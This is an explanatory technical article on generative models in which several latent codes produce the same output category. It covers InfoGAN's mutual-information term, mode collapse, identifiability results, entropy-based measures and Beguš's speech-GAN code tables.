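# Many-to-one encodings in generative models: interpreting several latent codes that produce the same output category

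## What it means for several codes to share one category

A generative model is a computer program, usually a neural network, that produces new images, recordings or text resembling its training data. Many such models build each output from a short list of numbers. Some of those numbers form a latent code, the part of the model's input or internal state whose value a researcher wants to interpret. In a model of spoken English, one value of the code might produce recordings of "suit" and another "water". When two or more codes produce the same word, digit or other category, the model has a many-to-one encoding. Beguš (2020), in *CiwGAN and fiwGAN*, found several such cases in a speech network. In a sample of 70 codes, two produced "dirty" and three produced "is".

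We can't tell from such a count whether the three codes for "is" are copies of one another or whether each stands for a different way of saying the word. We need a little notation to distinguish these possibilities.

### Generator, code and label

The generator is a function $G$ that takes a code $c$ and some noise $z$ and returns an output $x = G(z,c)$. The noise is a set of random numbers, new for every sample, that supplies the variation that the code doesn't determine. A second function $f$ assigns the output to a category, $y = f(x)$. For speech, $f$ may be a human listener. A phonetically trained speaker of American English transcribed the outputs of Beguš's five-word network. For images, $f$ can be a classifier. *Dist-GAN* (2018) labels points in the latent space by running a pretrained classifier on the images they generate, which works because classifiers are very accurate on simple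 data such as MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits.

Because $z$ varies, a code determines a distribution of outputs, $P(x|c)$, rather than a single output. Applying $f$ to those outputs gives a distribution of categories, $P(y|c)$. In the ideal case, two codes share a category when both put all their probability on the same $y$. Real models spread the probability over more categories, so in practice the same category only has to dominate for both codes.

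Whether an encoding is many-to-one depends on how the outputs are labelled, so the claim is incomplete without specifying the labelling. Suppose code $c_1$ yields "water" with the quick tapped consonant usual in American speech, and $c_2$ yields it with a crisp [t]. If the labels are spelled words, the encoding is many-to-one, but if they also record the consonant, the same model is one-to-one. At the extremes, all codes share a category if every output is labelled "speech", and hardly any do if each waveform is its own category. *Normalized mutual information is a biased measure for classification and community detection* (Jerdee, Kirkley and Newman, 2023) describes the same relation between towns and countries, where a person's town determines their country but not the reverse. Similarly, a code can determine the word without the word determining the code.

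### How training ties a code to the output

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced a way to train a generator against an opponent. The generative adversarial network, or GAN, has two parts. The generator turns random input into samples. The discriminator $D$ receives a mixture of real and generated samples and outputs $D(x)$, the probability that $x$ came from the real data. Training pushes $D$ towards correct judgements and pushes $G$ towards samples that $D$ misjudges:

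$$\min_G \max_D V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim \text{data}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

Goodfellow and colleagues proved that, with unlimited capacity, this game reaches its optimum when the generator's distribution equals the data distribution and $D(x)=\tfrac12$ everywhere. But the objective depends only on the overall distribution of outputs, not on which input produced which output, so a generator could reach the optimum with any mapping from inputs to outputs that produces this distribution.

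That is a problem for anyone who wants an interpretable code. Chen, Duan and colleagues (2016), in *InfoGAN*, split the generator's input into noise $z$ and a code $c$, and pointed out that a plain GAN can satisfy its objective with $P_G(x|c) = P_G(x)$. Changing the code would then make no difference to the distribution of outputs. Their remedy was to reward high mutual information between code and output. Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another, and here it equals

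$$I(c;x) = H(c) - H(c|x),$$

the uncertainty about the code before seeing the output minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards.

Computing $H(c|x)$ requires the true posterior $P(c|x)$, which is hard to obtain. InfoGAN therefore adds a third network, $Q$, which takes an output and returns an estimate $Q(c|x)$ of the code behind it. For any output, the expected value of $\log P(c|x)$ equals the expected value of $\log Q(c|x)$ plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence from $P$ to $Q$, a measure of mismatch that is never negative. Drop the divergence and what remains is a lower bound:

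$$L = \mathbb{E}[\log Q(c|x)] + H(c) \le I(c;x)$$

The bound is easy to estimate by drawing a code and some noise, generating $x$, passing $x$ to $Q$, and recording the log-probability that $Q$ gives to the code used. Training adjusts $G$ and $Q$ together to raise this log-probability, so the full objective is $\min_{G,Q}\max_D V(D,G) - \lambda L$, where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the added term. Chen and colleagues found $\lambda = 1$ sufficient for discrete codes.

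With ten equally likely codes, a $Q$ that guesses uniformly gives $L = 0$, and a $Q$ that is always right gives $L = H(c) = \ln 10 \approx 2.30$. On MNIST, Chen and colleagues' bound quickly rose to about 2.30. They also attached a $Q$ to an ordinary GAN, without training the generator to increase $L$, and concluded that the GAN's images carried little information about the code.

Reaching the maximum means that the output $x$ reveals the code $c$, but the category $y$ may not. Since $f$ computes $y$ from $x$, $y$ can carry no more information about $c$ than $x$ does: $I(c;y) \le I(c;x)$. A model with two codes for "water" can therefore score just as well on InfoGAN's added term, provided the two sets of recordings differ enough for $Q$ to separate them. Nothing in the term requires codes to match digits or words. When Chen and colleagues trained a version that also had two continuous codes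 and matched each of the ten categorical values to a digit, the result classified MNIST digits with 5% error, and they point out a 7 that it classified as a 9. Part of that error may come from how $Q$ handles real digits rather than from the generator, but either way the match between codes and digits was an imperfect by-product of training.

### One-hot and binary codes

Chen and colleagues' ten-way code is a one-hot vector, a list of $n$ variables in which exactly one equals 1 and the rest equal 0, so it allows $n$ classes. In a binary code, each variable can be 0 or 1 independently, so $n$ variables allow $2^n$ classes. Four words need four variables in a one-hot code ([1,0,0,0], [0,1,0,0], [0,0,1,0] and [0,0,0,1]) but only two in a binary code ([0,0], [0,1], [1,0] and [1,1]). Beguš built two speech networks, ciwGAN with one-hot codes and fiwGAN with binary codes. In ciwGAN, $Q$ ends in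 a softmax, which spreads a total probability of 1 over the $n$ classes, while in fiwGAN it ends in sigmoids, which estimate each bit separately.

The choice between one-hot and binary codes affects how many codes are left over. A designer can give a one-hot code exactly as many values as there are categories, if that number is known, but the number of binary codes is always a power of two. Beguš's largest training set held about 6,229 distinct words. Twelve bits would have allowed only 4,096 codes, so the network used thirteen, which allowed 8,192. Nearly 2,000 codes therefore have no word of their own, but each still produces some sound.

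Two binary codes can differ in anywhere from one bit to all of them, whereas any two one-hot codes differ by the same amount. Two binary codes for the same word can therefore share most of their bits. Throughout, "code" means a setting of the whole vector. A single bit does not encode a word, although it may correspond to a property that several words share, such as the presence of an [s].

### Ways of being redundant

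Codes for the same category are alternative codes if the model uses only one of them at a time. The values of a one-hot or binary input are alternatives by construction, since each sample starts from a single setting. Parallel carriers are units that are active together and carry the same information. For example, several hidden units in a network may all encode that the current word is "water". Parallel carriers may also occur among the latents of a sparse autoencoder, which decomposes a model's activations into many learned components.

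Alternative codes and parallel carriers differ in what happens when one is removed. If we stop sampling one of two alternative codes for "water", the recordings made from that code disappear, but the other code works as before. If we silence one of two parallel carriers, the output may not change, because the second unit still carries the information. Beguš's repeated words are alternative codes, so they are not evidence about parallel carriers.

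Two codes that share a category can be exact duplicates or within-category variants. They are exact duplicates when $P(x|c_1) = P(x|c_2)$, so that nothing in an output shows which code produced it. Even a perfect $Q$ can then do no better than guess in proportion to how often each code occurs. They are variants when their outputs share a label but differ in distribution in something finer, such as accent, speaking rate or the slant of a digit. Two codes can also fall between these cases, with outputs that overlap for some values of the noise and not for others. InfoGAN's added term penalises exact duplicates, because they make the code unrecoverable, but it doesn't penalise variants that $Q$ can separate. Beguš suggests that the repeated codes may be variants, because frequent words vary more in speech and the network could use separate codes for separate pronunciations. This is a plausible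 reading of the outputs, but Beguš did not test it.

A mixed code has the reverse fault, since it produces several categories. In Beguš's five-word network, one code gave "water" in 61 of 100 samples and "oily" in 26. Another code gave "water" 84 times. The most-frequent-word rule therefore assigns both codes to "water", although the first was badly mixed. Describing the two codes only as redundant would miss that the first was also the network's main source of "oily".

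### Mode collapse

When a GAN's generator maps too many values of $z$ to the same $x$, its samples lose the diversity of the data. Goodfellow and colleagues called this "the Helvetica scenario", and it is now known as mode collapse. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) explains one way it may arise. If the generator is in effect trained against a fixed discriminator, it does best by mapping every $z$ to the single point that the discriminator rates most likely to be real. The discriminator then learns to reject that point, and the generator moves to another. On a toy data set made of several clusters, the generator cycled among the clusters, producing one at a time. According to the tutorial, complete collapse is rare in practice, but partial collapse is common. For example, a generator may produce many images with the same colours and textures, or several views of the same dog.

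Some definitions of mode collapse don't clearly distinguish it from many-to-one encoding. *A survey on GANs for computer vision* (2022) describes it as different latent inputs producing "the same class outputs". Taken literally, this would mean that every model of handwritten digits has mode collapse, since a continuum of inputs maps to only ten digits. *Generative Adversarial Networks and Adversarial Autoencoders* (2021) instead describes it as several $z$ values mapping to the same generated data point. *Diversity-Sensitive Conditional Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) is more precise still and defines a mode as a set of images that all lie within some distance $\alpha$ of one image. This last definition is preferable because distance between images doesn't depend on labels.

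On this definition, either phenomenon can occur without the other. A model with two codes for "water", each giving hundreds of different pronunciations, has a many-to-one encoding and no collapse. If a model instead has ten codes, one for each digit, and each code always produces the same drawing regardless of the noise, it has a one-to-one encoding with severe collapse. Exact duplicates need not involve collapse either. If the output depends on $z$ but not on $c$, all the codes are duplicates of each other, yet the samples may be as varied as the data.

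### Entropy and a worked example

The quantities that measure all this come from a code table, which records how often each code yields each category. Let $C$ be the code and $Y$ the category. Entropy is the average uncertainty about a variable,

$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y),$$

in bits when the logarithm has base 2. (Chen and colleagues' 2.30 is in natural units.) There are two conditional entropies:

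$$H(Y|C) = -\sum_{c,y} p(c,y)\log_2 p(y|c), \qquad H(C|Y) = -\sum_{c,y} p(c,y)\log_2 p(c|y)$$

$H(Y|C)$ is the uncertainty about the category given the code, and it rises when individual codes produce more than one category. $H(C|Y)$ is the uncertainty about the code given the category, and it rises when several codes share a category. Both are related to the mutual information by $I(C;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y|C) = H(C) - H(C|Y)$.

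Take four equally likely codes and three words.

| Code | Probability of the code | "water" | "suit" | "year" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $c_1$ | 1/4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $c_2$ | 1/4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $c_3$ | 1/4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| $c_4$ | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The code has $H(C) = 2$ bits. "Water" has probability 1/2 and the other words 1/4 each, so $H(Y) = 1.5$ bits. Each code always produces the same word, so $H(Y|C) = 0$. Hearing "suit" or "year" identifies the code, but hearing "water" leaves $c_1$ and $c_2$ equally likely, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. "Water" occurs half the time, so $H(C|Y) = 0.5$ bits and $I(C;Y) = 1.5$ bits.

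Now let $c_2$ yield "water" and "year" equally often. $H(Y|C)$ rises from 0 to 0.25 bits because $c_2$ is now mixed. $H(C|Y)$ also rises, to about 0.69 bits, because "year" is now ambiguous too. The two entropies measure different faults, but a single faulty code can raise both.

Normalised mutual information rescales $I(C;Y)$ to lie between 0 and 1, most often by dividing by the average of the two entropies:

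$$\mathrm{NMI} = \frac{I(C;Y)}{\tfrac12[H(C)+H(Y)]}$$

For the table above that is $1.5/1.75 \approx 0.86$, but the figure depends on the divisor. In the Python library scikit-learn, `sklearn.metrics.normalized_mutual_info_score` divides by the arithmetic mean of the two entropies by default (the geometric mean before version 0.22) and also offers the minimum and the maximum. Dividing by the larger entropy gives 0.75 here, and dividing by the smaller gives a perfect 1. Jerdee and colleagues prefer to divide by the entropy of the true labels alone, which on its own also gives 1 here. They combine that divisor with a correction to the mutual information itself, because the uncorrected version doesn't penalise surplus groups such as the spare code for "water".

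The symmetric version can give the same score to a model with redundant codes and a model with a mixed code. With the roles of codes and words exchanged, three codes cover four equally likely words, and the most common code is split evenly between "water" and "oily". The score is again 0.86, even though this model has a mixed code and no redundancy. Only the separate conditional entropies show which fault is present.

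The code table is the same whether or not $c_1$ and $c_2$ are exact duplicates, so the answer has to come from the recordings. If the codes are duplicates, the recordings leave the same 0.5 bits of uncertainty about the code as the word does, and InfoGAN's bound can't exceed 1.5 bits. If recordings from the two codes can always be told apart, the bound can reach the full 2 bits.

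## Predicting when a model will use several codes for one category

We can often predict that several codes will share a category from the number of codes and how often the model uses each one, both of which are known before training. The training objective also matters, but it is harder to check because it may give one-to-one and many-to-one encodings the same score.

### More codes than categories

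Suppose a model has $K$ codes, the data have $M$ categories, and one category dominates each code's outputs. If $K > M$, at least two codes must share a dominant category, and at least $K - M$ codes are surplus, meaning beyond one per category. For example, a model with twenty codes for the ten digits has at least ten surplus codes, however well it is trained. A GAN with a fixed code distribution can't leave the surplus codes unused, because training keeps sampling every code and the discriminator evaluates the outputs.

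The conditional entropies give a finer version of this count. The two expressions for $I(C;Y)$ rearrange to

$$H(C|Y) - H(Y|C) = H(C) - H(Y).$$

The designer sets the entropy of the code, $H(C)$. If the generator reproduces the category frequencies of the data, we can calculate the entropy of the category, $H(Y)$, from the data, so we know $H(C) - H(Y)$ before training. Twenty equally likely codes have an entropy of 4.32 bits and ten equally common digits have 3.32 bits, so knowing the digit must leave at least 1 bit of uncertainty about the code. With only two equally likely codes, $H(C)$ is 1 bit and the difference is negative, so knowing the code must leave at least 2.32 bits of uncertainty about the digit.

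This doesn't determine whether the surplus codes become exact duplicates or within-category variants. In an InfoGAN, though, we can calculate what duplicates cost. Suppose two of $K$ equally likely codes become exact duplicates. When an output comes from either of them, $Q$ can only guess, which is 1 bit of uncertainty, and such outputs make up $2/K$ of the total. The mutual information therefore falls from $\log_2 K$ to

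$$I(C;X) = \log_2 K - \frac{2}{K}.$$

If $m$ of the $K$ codes are duplicates of each other, the loss is $(m/K)\log_2 m$ bits. At $K = 10$, the loss is 0.2 of 3.32 bits for two duplicates and 0.8 bits for four.

Variants that $Q$ can tell apart avoid this loss, so InfoGAN training pushes surplus codes towards them, even if a person wouldn't notice the difference. Codes with identical outputs in a trained InfoGAN suggest that the added term was too weak or that training stopped too early.

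A single duplicated pair lowers the mutual information less as the number of codes grows. In a network with 8,192 codes, like the largest of Beguš's speech networks, one pair lowers it by only about 0.0002 bits, although the reduction reaches a full bit if every code has a duplicate. When the codes are binary, $Q$ estimates each bit separately. If two duplicates differ in three bits, $Q$ can do no better than chance on each of the three, so InfoGAN's lower bound falls three times as far as the mutual information does. Other things being equal, duplicates that differ in a single bit therefore lower the bound least.

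In *Disentangling by Factorising*, Kim and Mnih (2018) tried InfoGAN on MNIST with different numbers of codes. They started from Chen and colleagues' setup, which had one ten-way categorical code, two continuous codes and 62 noise variables. Although the categorical code had as many values as there are digits, the results varied between training runs. In five randomly chosen runs, different values of the categorical code produced overlapping sets of digits, and changing a continuous code could change the digit. The digit often changed even when Kim and Mnih fixed the codes and varied only the noise.

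With a two-way code, the continuous codes and the noise both carried more information about the digit. The entropy calculation predicts this, since a two-way code leaves at least 2.32 bits for the other inputs to determine. With a twenty-way code, the noise carried less information about the digit than with the two-way code, but the continuous codes still carried some, even though twenty codes were more than enough to specify the digit. So having more codes than categories doesn't guarantee that each code will produce only one category.

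Kim and Mnih judged these runs from grids of sample images and gave no scores, so we don't know how many of the twenty codes shared a digit. Their InfoGAN was also unstable, and its discriminator eventually rated every input as real. They took their results from well before that point, and a more stable version had the same problems with the codes, so the instability probably wasn't the cause.

They also tried the stable version on images of simple shapes. The model had a three-way code, with one value for each shape, and four continuous codes for horizontal position, vertical position, size and orientation. In the best-scoring run, the model learned only size properly, and the three-way code carried information about position. Matching the number of codes to the number of categories doesn't ensure that the codes will represent those categories.

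### Categories with unequal frequencies

Even with equal numbers of codes and categories, the frequencies may not fit. The share of category $y$ in the outputs is

$$p(y) = \sum_c p(c)\,p(y|c).$$

If ten codes each have probability 0.1, each can contribute at most 0.1 to a category's total probability. A category that makes up 40% of the data therefore needs at least four codes. If a category makes up only 5%, any code that produces it must produce other categories at least half the time. More generally, for each of $K$ equally likely codes to produce a single category, every category's share of the data must be a whole multiple of $1/K$.

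If one of ten categories has 40% of the data, three have 10% each and six have 5% each, the simplest way to assign ten equal codes to them is as follows.

| Categories | Share of the data | Codes' worth of probability | Codes assigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| One common | 40% | 4 | Four codes of its own |
| Three middling | 10% each | 1 each | One code each |
| Six rare | 5% each | 0.5 each | Three codes, each split between two categories |

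The common category leaves 2 bits of uncertainty about its code and occurs 40% of the time, so $H(C|Y) = 0.8$ bits. The three mixed codes give $H(Y|C) = 0.3$ bits. The difference of 0.5 bits necessarily equals the entropy of the codes (3.32 bits) minus that of the categories (2.82 bits). The normalised mutual information is 0.82. Although there are as many codes as categories, the mismatch has produced both shared categories and mixed codes.

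This argument assumes that the generator reproduces the frequencies in the data. If it instead gave each rare category its own code, each would make up 10% of the outputs, and the discriminator could learn that these categories appear too often. A generator might also drop a rare category. In practice, some error of both kinds can remain after training, so the calculation predicts where problems will arise but not exactly which codes will produce which category.

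### Matching the code frequencies to the data

An obvious remedy is to give the codes the same unequal probabilities as the categories. *Elastic-InfoGAN* (Ojha, Singh and colleagues, 2019) compares this with learning the probabilities during training. The experiments used 50 imbalanced versions of MNIST, in which a digit's share of the images ranges from about 2% to 21%. They also used rendered cars and chairs (ten models of each), five kinds of object from ShapeNet, and video frames of 40 people from YouTube-Faces.

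Learning the probabilities takes a trick, because training adjusts parameters by following gradients and drawing a discrete code has no useful gradient. If we add independent random numbers $g_i$ from a Gumbel distribution to the log-probabilities $\log p_i$ and pick the largest sum, we pick code $i$ with probability $p_i$. The Gumbel-softmax method replaces that pick with a smooth approximation,

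$$c_i = \frac{\exp((\log p_i + g_i)/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp((\log p_j + g_j)/\tau)}.$$

When $\tau$ is small, the result is almost one-hot. Ojha and colleagues set $\tau$ to 0.1. They started from equal probabilities because training went poorly when the initial values were very uneven.

The second change was a contrastive loss, which trains $Q$ to give similar features to an image and a slightly altered copy of it, and different features to different images. For digits, the alterations were small rotations and zooms, meant to discourage $Q$ from grouping digits by properties such as angle. Elastic-InfoGAN combines the contrastive loss with the learned probabilities.

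Ojha and colleagues scored each model by generating 1,000 images per code, labelling them with a pretrained classifier (98% accurate on MNIST) and calculating the normalised mutual information between codes and labels.

| Code probabilities | MNIST | YouTube-Faces | Cars | Chairs | ShapeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.777 | 0.666 | 0.499 | 0.253 | 0.638 |
| True class shares | 0.783 | 0.694 | 0.451 | 0.174 | 0.549 |
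| Learned | 0.836 | 0.760 | 0.400 | 0.236 | 0.603 |
| True class shares, with contrastive loss | 0.801 | 0.742 | 0.784 | 0.592 | 0.531 |
| Learned, with contrastive loss (Elastic-InfoGAN) | 0.889 | 0.792 | 0.850 | 0.650 | 0.790 |

On MNIST, the average score was only 0.006 higher with the true shares than with equal probabilities. The scores varied across the 50 versions with a standard deviation of nearly 0.05, so the standard error of each average was about 0.007, and the difference isn't evidence of any gain. On cars, chairs and ShapeNet, the average was lower with the true shares.

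That is surprising, because the frequency mismatch on MNIST was large enough to matter. For two of the imbalanced versions, assigning the digits by hand to ten equally likely codes, matching their frequencies as closely as possible, gives a score of about 0.82, or about 0.8 if the divisor is the larger entropy. A perfect score is impossible in these versions when the codes are equally likely. It becomes possible when the code probabilities match the true digit frequencies, because each digit can then have a code with the same probability, but the model still scored only 0.783.

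One reason is that nothing requires $Q$ to group images by digit. Ojha and colleagues found models that grouped digits by rotation and cars by the direction they faced. Correct class shares don't help if the codes represent something other than class. The results on cars fit this explanation well, since adding the contrastive loss to the true shares raised the score from 0.451 to 0.784. On MNIST the same addition raised it only from 0.783 to 0.801, so something else was probably limiting that model's score.

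Ojha and colleagues suggest that a class's share of the images may be the wrong target. Two nearly identical 0s add little more variety than one, so the effective share of a class may differ from its nominal share. They present this as a hypothesis that needs further investigation.

Fixed unequal probabilities may also make training harder. When all ten codes have probability 0.1 and the digits are balanced, any of the 3,628,800 ways of pairing codes with digits gives a perfect one-to-one code, but only one pairing does when the probabilities are fixed and all different. If the code with probability 0.2 starts producing a digit that should make up 3% of the images, it has to switch to another digit or become mixed. A learned probability can shrink to match the share of the digit the code already produces. This would explain why learned probabilities beat the true shares on all five data sets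 when the contrastive loss was used, but Ojha and colleagues didn't test it.

Learning the probabilities alone lowered the average score on cars, chairs and ShapeNet. We also can't tell from the scores whether the improvements came from fewer shared categories or fewer mixed codes, because normalised mutual information combines the two. Ojha and colleagues also report an entropy score, but it averages the two faults.

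Even with the full model, Ojha and colleagues point out a few redundant codes on YouTube-Faces, including the 7th and 13th in their grid of sample faces. The dataset was severely imbalanced. Five people had more than 5% of the images each and the rarest had about 0.5%, whereas 40 equal codes would each cover 2.5%. Because there were also 40 people, whenever two codes represent the same person, someone else has no code of their own.

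The paper doesn't explain these leftover codes, but two features of the method may contribute. The contrastive loss treats every image as its own class, so it sometimes pushes apart two frames of the same person. Ojha and colleagues calculate that this affects about 3.6% of the pairs it separates. Also, InfoGAN's added term includes $H(c)$, which is highest when all codes are equally likely. The model could in principle learn a probability near zero for a spare code, but the objective as written discourages this.

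### Why a good fit doesn't select the one-to-one code

Even when the number and frequencies of the codes match the data perfectly, the objective may not favour a one-to-one code. Suppose two models are trained on balanced digits with ten equally likely codes. In the first, each code produces a different digit. The second is the same except that one code produces all the left-leaning 3s and 8s, and another produces all the right-leaning ones. If half of each digit leans each way, both models generate the same distribution of images, so the discriminator can't separate them. $Q$ can recover the code in both, so the mutual information is 3.32 bits in both. InfoGAN's objective therefore gives them the same score, although two of the second model's codes each produce both 3s and 8s.

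Statisticians call this a failure of identifiability. A model is identifiable if the distribution of the data determines its parameters, perhaps except for harmless changes such as renumbering the codes. *Indeterminacy in Latent Variable Models* (Xi, 2022) describes the corresponding problem for latent values, in which the data don't contain enough information to choose between two or more of them.

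*Posterior Collapse and Latent Variable Non-identifiability* (Wang, Blei and Cunningham, 2021) studies the extreme case in which the latent variable doesn't affect the likelihood of the data, so all the codes are exact duplicates. Its example is a variational autoencoder (VAE), which pairs a generator with an encoder that infers the latent variables from the data. A categorical variable chooses between two components. When the data form two well-separated clusters, the likelihood reaches the same maximum whether each component produces a different cluster or each produces the whole data set. When the data form only one cluster, a best fit can make both components copies of it, which is the surplus-code problem with no penalty for duplicates.

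InfoGAN's added term would rule out the solution in which both components produce everything, because $Q$ couldn't recover the code from the output. Wang and colleagues rule it out by building a VAE in which different latent values always give different output distributions. Under either approach, several codes can still produce different variants of the same category.

Even if an unrestricted model fits the data well, we can't expect it to reveal how many categories the data really have. *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (2025) notes that a model with no limits on its generator or its latent distribution is trivially non-identifiable. *End-to-End Identifiable Recurrent Switching Dynamical Systems* (2026) shows that even the number of components in a latent mixture can be unrecoverable. A flexible invertible function can turn a mixture with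 three components into a uniform distribution, and another can turn the uniform distribution into a mixture with five. If the generator undoes these changes, the outputs stay the same.

Learning the code probabilities also gives a model more freedom. *Identifiability of latent variable models with flexible latent distributions* (2026) proves, for the class of models it studies, that exact identifiability fails almost everywhere when the latent distribution is left free, even if its mean, variance and any finite number of further moments are fixed. This suggests that the flexibility that helped Elastic-InfoGAN also has a drawback, although the theorem isn't about GANs.

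Restrictions can restore identifiability. Kivva and colleagues proved one such result in 2022, restated in *On the Identifiability of Regime-Switching Models with Multi-Lag Dependencies* (2026). It assumes that the latent variables come from a mixture of Gaussian distributions and that the generator is piecewise linear and satisfies a weak form of the one-to-one condition. The data then determine the mixture up to an affine transformation (a linear map plus a shift). An invertible affine transformation can't split or merge Gaussian components, so it preserves their number and probabilities.

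For discrete latents, *Deep Discrete Encoders* (2025) identifies layers of binary variables up to renumbering, under assumptions about how the variables connect to the data. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) does the same for a hierarchy of discrete concepts. Its proof recovers the states of each concept as the coarsest grouping that preserves their predictions. This grouping would merge exact duplicates, which predict the same things, but keep variants apart. If people write 7 both with and without a crossbar, even a perfectly identified model could have two codes for 7, because identification recovers the components that generated the data, which needn't match our labels.

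Many of these theorems assume that the generator is invertible, or nearly so, which rules out different codes that produce exactly the same output. *Mechanistic Independence* (Matthes, Han and Shen, 2025) relaxes this assumption by allowing distant latent values to produce the same output, as long as neighbouring values don't. For example, listing the objects in an image in a different order gives a different latent description of the same picture. However, the paper's theorems require each factor to vary continuously, so they don't cover categorical codes.

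In *I Predict Therefore I Am*, Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025) allow discrete latents and many-to-one generators. They model text as generated from discrete concepts and argue that a language model's internal representations are approximately a linear transformation of the log-probabilities of those concepts given the text. The approximation improves as the most probable combination of concepts approaches certainty. When two equally likely combinations are exact duplicates, neither can have a probability above one half, so the result does not help in this hardest case.

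As stated, the theorem also requires an invertible matrix built from differences between probability distributions over all the concept values, but each column of that matrix sums to zero, so it can't be invertible. *Concept Component Analysis* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, drops this condition but still assumes that the text almost completely determines the concepts. It also warns that many different sets of concepts can reproduce the same representations, and that several may fit equally well even when training favours solutions with few active concepts.

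Training the same model several times from different random starting points gives some evidence on identifiability. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes consistency between runs from agreement with the true factors behind the data. Kim and Mnih's InfoGAN runs were not consistent, since the codes divided the digits differently each time. If two codes share a digit in only some runs, the sharing is probably due to chance in training. If they share it in every run, the cause is more likely to lie in the data or the design, such as a common digit that needs two codes. But consistency alone doesn't show that the two codes mark a distinction a person would recognise.

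## Finding which category each code produces

Training doesn't name the codes, so we have to generate samples from each code and label them before we can say that two codes share a category. Beguš's speech networks show how this works and where it goes wrong. The networks have between five and 8,192 codes, and the counts for the smaller networks are detailed enough to check the conclusions.

### Building the code table

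The smallest network is a ciwGAN with five one-hot codes. Beguš trained it on 3,205 recordings of "oily", "rag", "suit", "water" and "year" from TIMIT, a corpus of American English with more than 600 speakers. The generator takes 100 numbers as input, of which five are the code and 95 are noise drawn uniformly between −1 and 1.

After 8,011 training steps, Beguš generated 100 recordings for each code, using the same 100 sets of noise values each time. Sharing the noise ensures that differences between the codes' recordings don't come from different noise values. We can also hold one set of noise values fixed and change only the code. In a later ten-word network, this produced mostly different words, often with one or two exceptions.

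The person who transcribed the recordings wasn't a co-author and didn't know the exact details of the experiment. An annotator who expects "water" from a code is more likely to hear it, so it is also best to shuffle the recordings and hide the codes. A fixed rule determined the label for each transcription. Any transcription containing "water" counted as "water", including about 15 that sounded like "watery", a word that wasn't in the training data. Recordings that fitted none of the five words went into a separate column.

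| Code | "suit" | "year" | "water" | "oily" | "rag" | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $c_1$ | 72 | 21 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| $c_2$ | 12 | 70 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| $c_3$ | 0 | 0 | 84 | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| $c_4$ | 0 | 0 | 61 | 26 | 0 | 13 |
| $c_5$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 98 | 2 |

To test whether the code predicts the label, Beguš used multinomial logistic regression. It gives each code its own probability for each label,

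$$P(y|c) = \frac{\exp(\beta_{y,c})}{\sum_{y'} \exp(\beta_{y',c})},$$

where the scores $\beta_{y,c}$ are chosen to fit the data. With only the code as a predictor, the best fit reproduces the rows of the table, so the fitted probability of "water" from $c_3$ is 0.84. Beguš compared this model with one that ignores the code, using the Akaike information criterion (AIC). For a model with $k$ parameters and likelihood $L$, the AIC is $2k - 2\ln L$, and lower is better. The model with the code scored 674.7 and the model without it scored 1,707.1.

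This is overwhelming evidence that the codes differ, but not that each code has its own word. The gap in log-likelihood between the two models equals the number of recordings times the mutual information between code and label, which is 1.55 bits when calculated from the table. If $c_3$ and $c_4$ had both produced "water" every time, and each of the other three codes had always produced its own word, the mutual information would have been 1.92 bits. A network with two codes for "water" and none for "oily" could therefore have passed the test more easily than the real one did.

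With enough samples, even very weak codes pass. In *Unsupervised Learning and Representation of Mandarin Tonal Categories by a Generative CNN*, Schenck and Beguš (2025) trained three ciwGANs with four codes each on Mandarin syllables, one on male speakers, one on female speakers and one on both. Mandarin has four main tones, which are pitch patterns that distinguish words. Schenck and Beguš generated 9,840 recordings from each network, measured the pitch over time and fitted a regression with a smooth pitch curve for each code, rather than labelling the outputs by ear.

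The code significantly predicted pitch in all three networks ($p < 0.001$), but it explained only about 2% of the variation in pitch in the female and mixed networks, compared with 12% in the male network. In the real recordings, the tone explained 27%. Only the male network consistently encoded four tones, and two of the mixed network's codes had average pitch curves that were hard to tell apart. Those two codes may still differ in something other than pitch, such as the consonant or the speaker. But having four codes for four tones did not ensure that each tone got its own code.

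### Naming an ambiguous code

In the five-word table, $c_3$ and $c_4$ both produce "water" most often. The majority rule, which names each code after its most frequent word, therefore leaves "oily" without a code. When two codes have the same most frequent word, Beguš instead compares the share of each word's recordings that each code produced. $c_4$ produced 72% of the recordings of "oily" (26 of 36) but 42% of the recordings of "water" (61 of 145), so Beguš assigns $c_4$ to "oily" and $c_3$ to "water".

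The majority rule uses $P(y|c)$, and the relative-share rule uses $P(c|y)$. If we set the generator to $c_4$, we should expect "water", whichever name we give the code. If we hear "oily" and have to guess which code produced it, we should choose $c_4$. Both statements are true, and they seem to conflict only because we want a single name for each code.

Beguš prefers "oily" because $c_4$ may really be the code for "oily", and imperfect training may be why it produces another word more often. That may be right. But looking for a word not yet assigned to another code will tend to produce a one-to-one list of names even if the network's encoding isn't one-to-one, so the list isn't evidence of a one-to-one encoding. The one-to-one names also match fewer of the 500 recordings, 350 compared with 385 for the majority rule's names.

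The two codes aren't exact duplicates under either rule. If they were, their outputs would split between "water" and "oily" in the same proportions, apart from sampling error, and a difference as large as 84 to 10 versus 61 to 26 would arise by chance only about once in a thousand samples.

Beguš then trained the same network to 19,244 steps and generated new recordings from the same noise. For $c_4$, "oily" rose from 26 to 37 and "water" fell from 61 to 48. With the code and noise held fixed, some recordings changed from "water" to "oily", although a few changed the other way. The overall shift is what we would expect if $c_4$ were slowly becoming the code for "oily".

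But "water" was still more common, so the majority rule still finds no code for "oily". The rise is also weak evidence on its own, because a difference between 26 and 37 out of 100 would arise by chance about one time in ten if we treat the two samples as independent. Beguš also saw no sign of further improvement after 46,002 steps. The later counts show that $c_4$ was still a mixed code after more than twice as much training, but we can't tell from them whether it would ever have become a reliable code for "oily".

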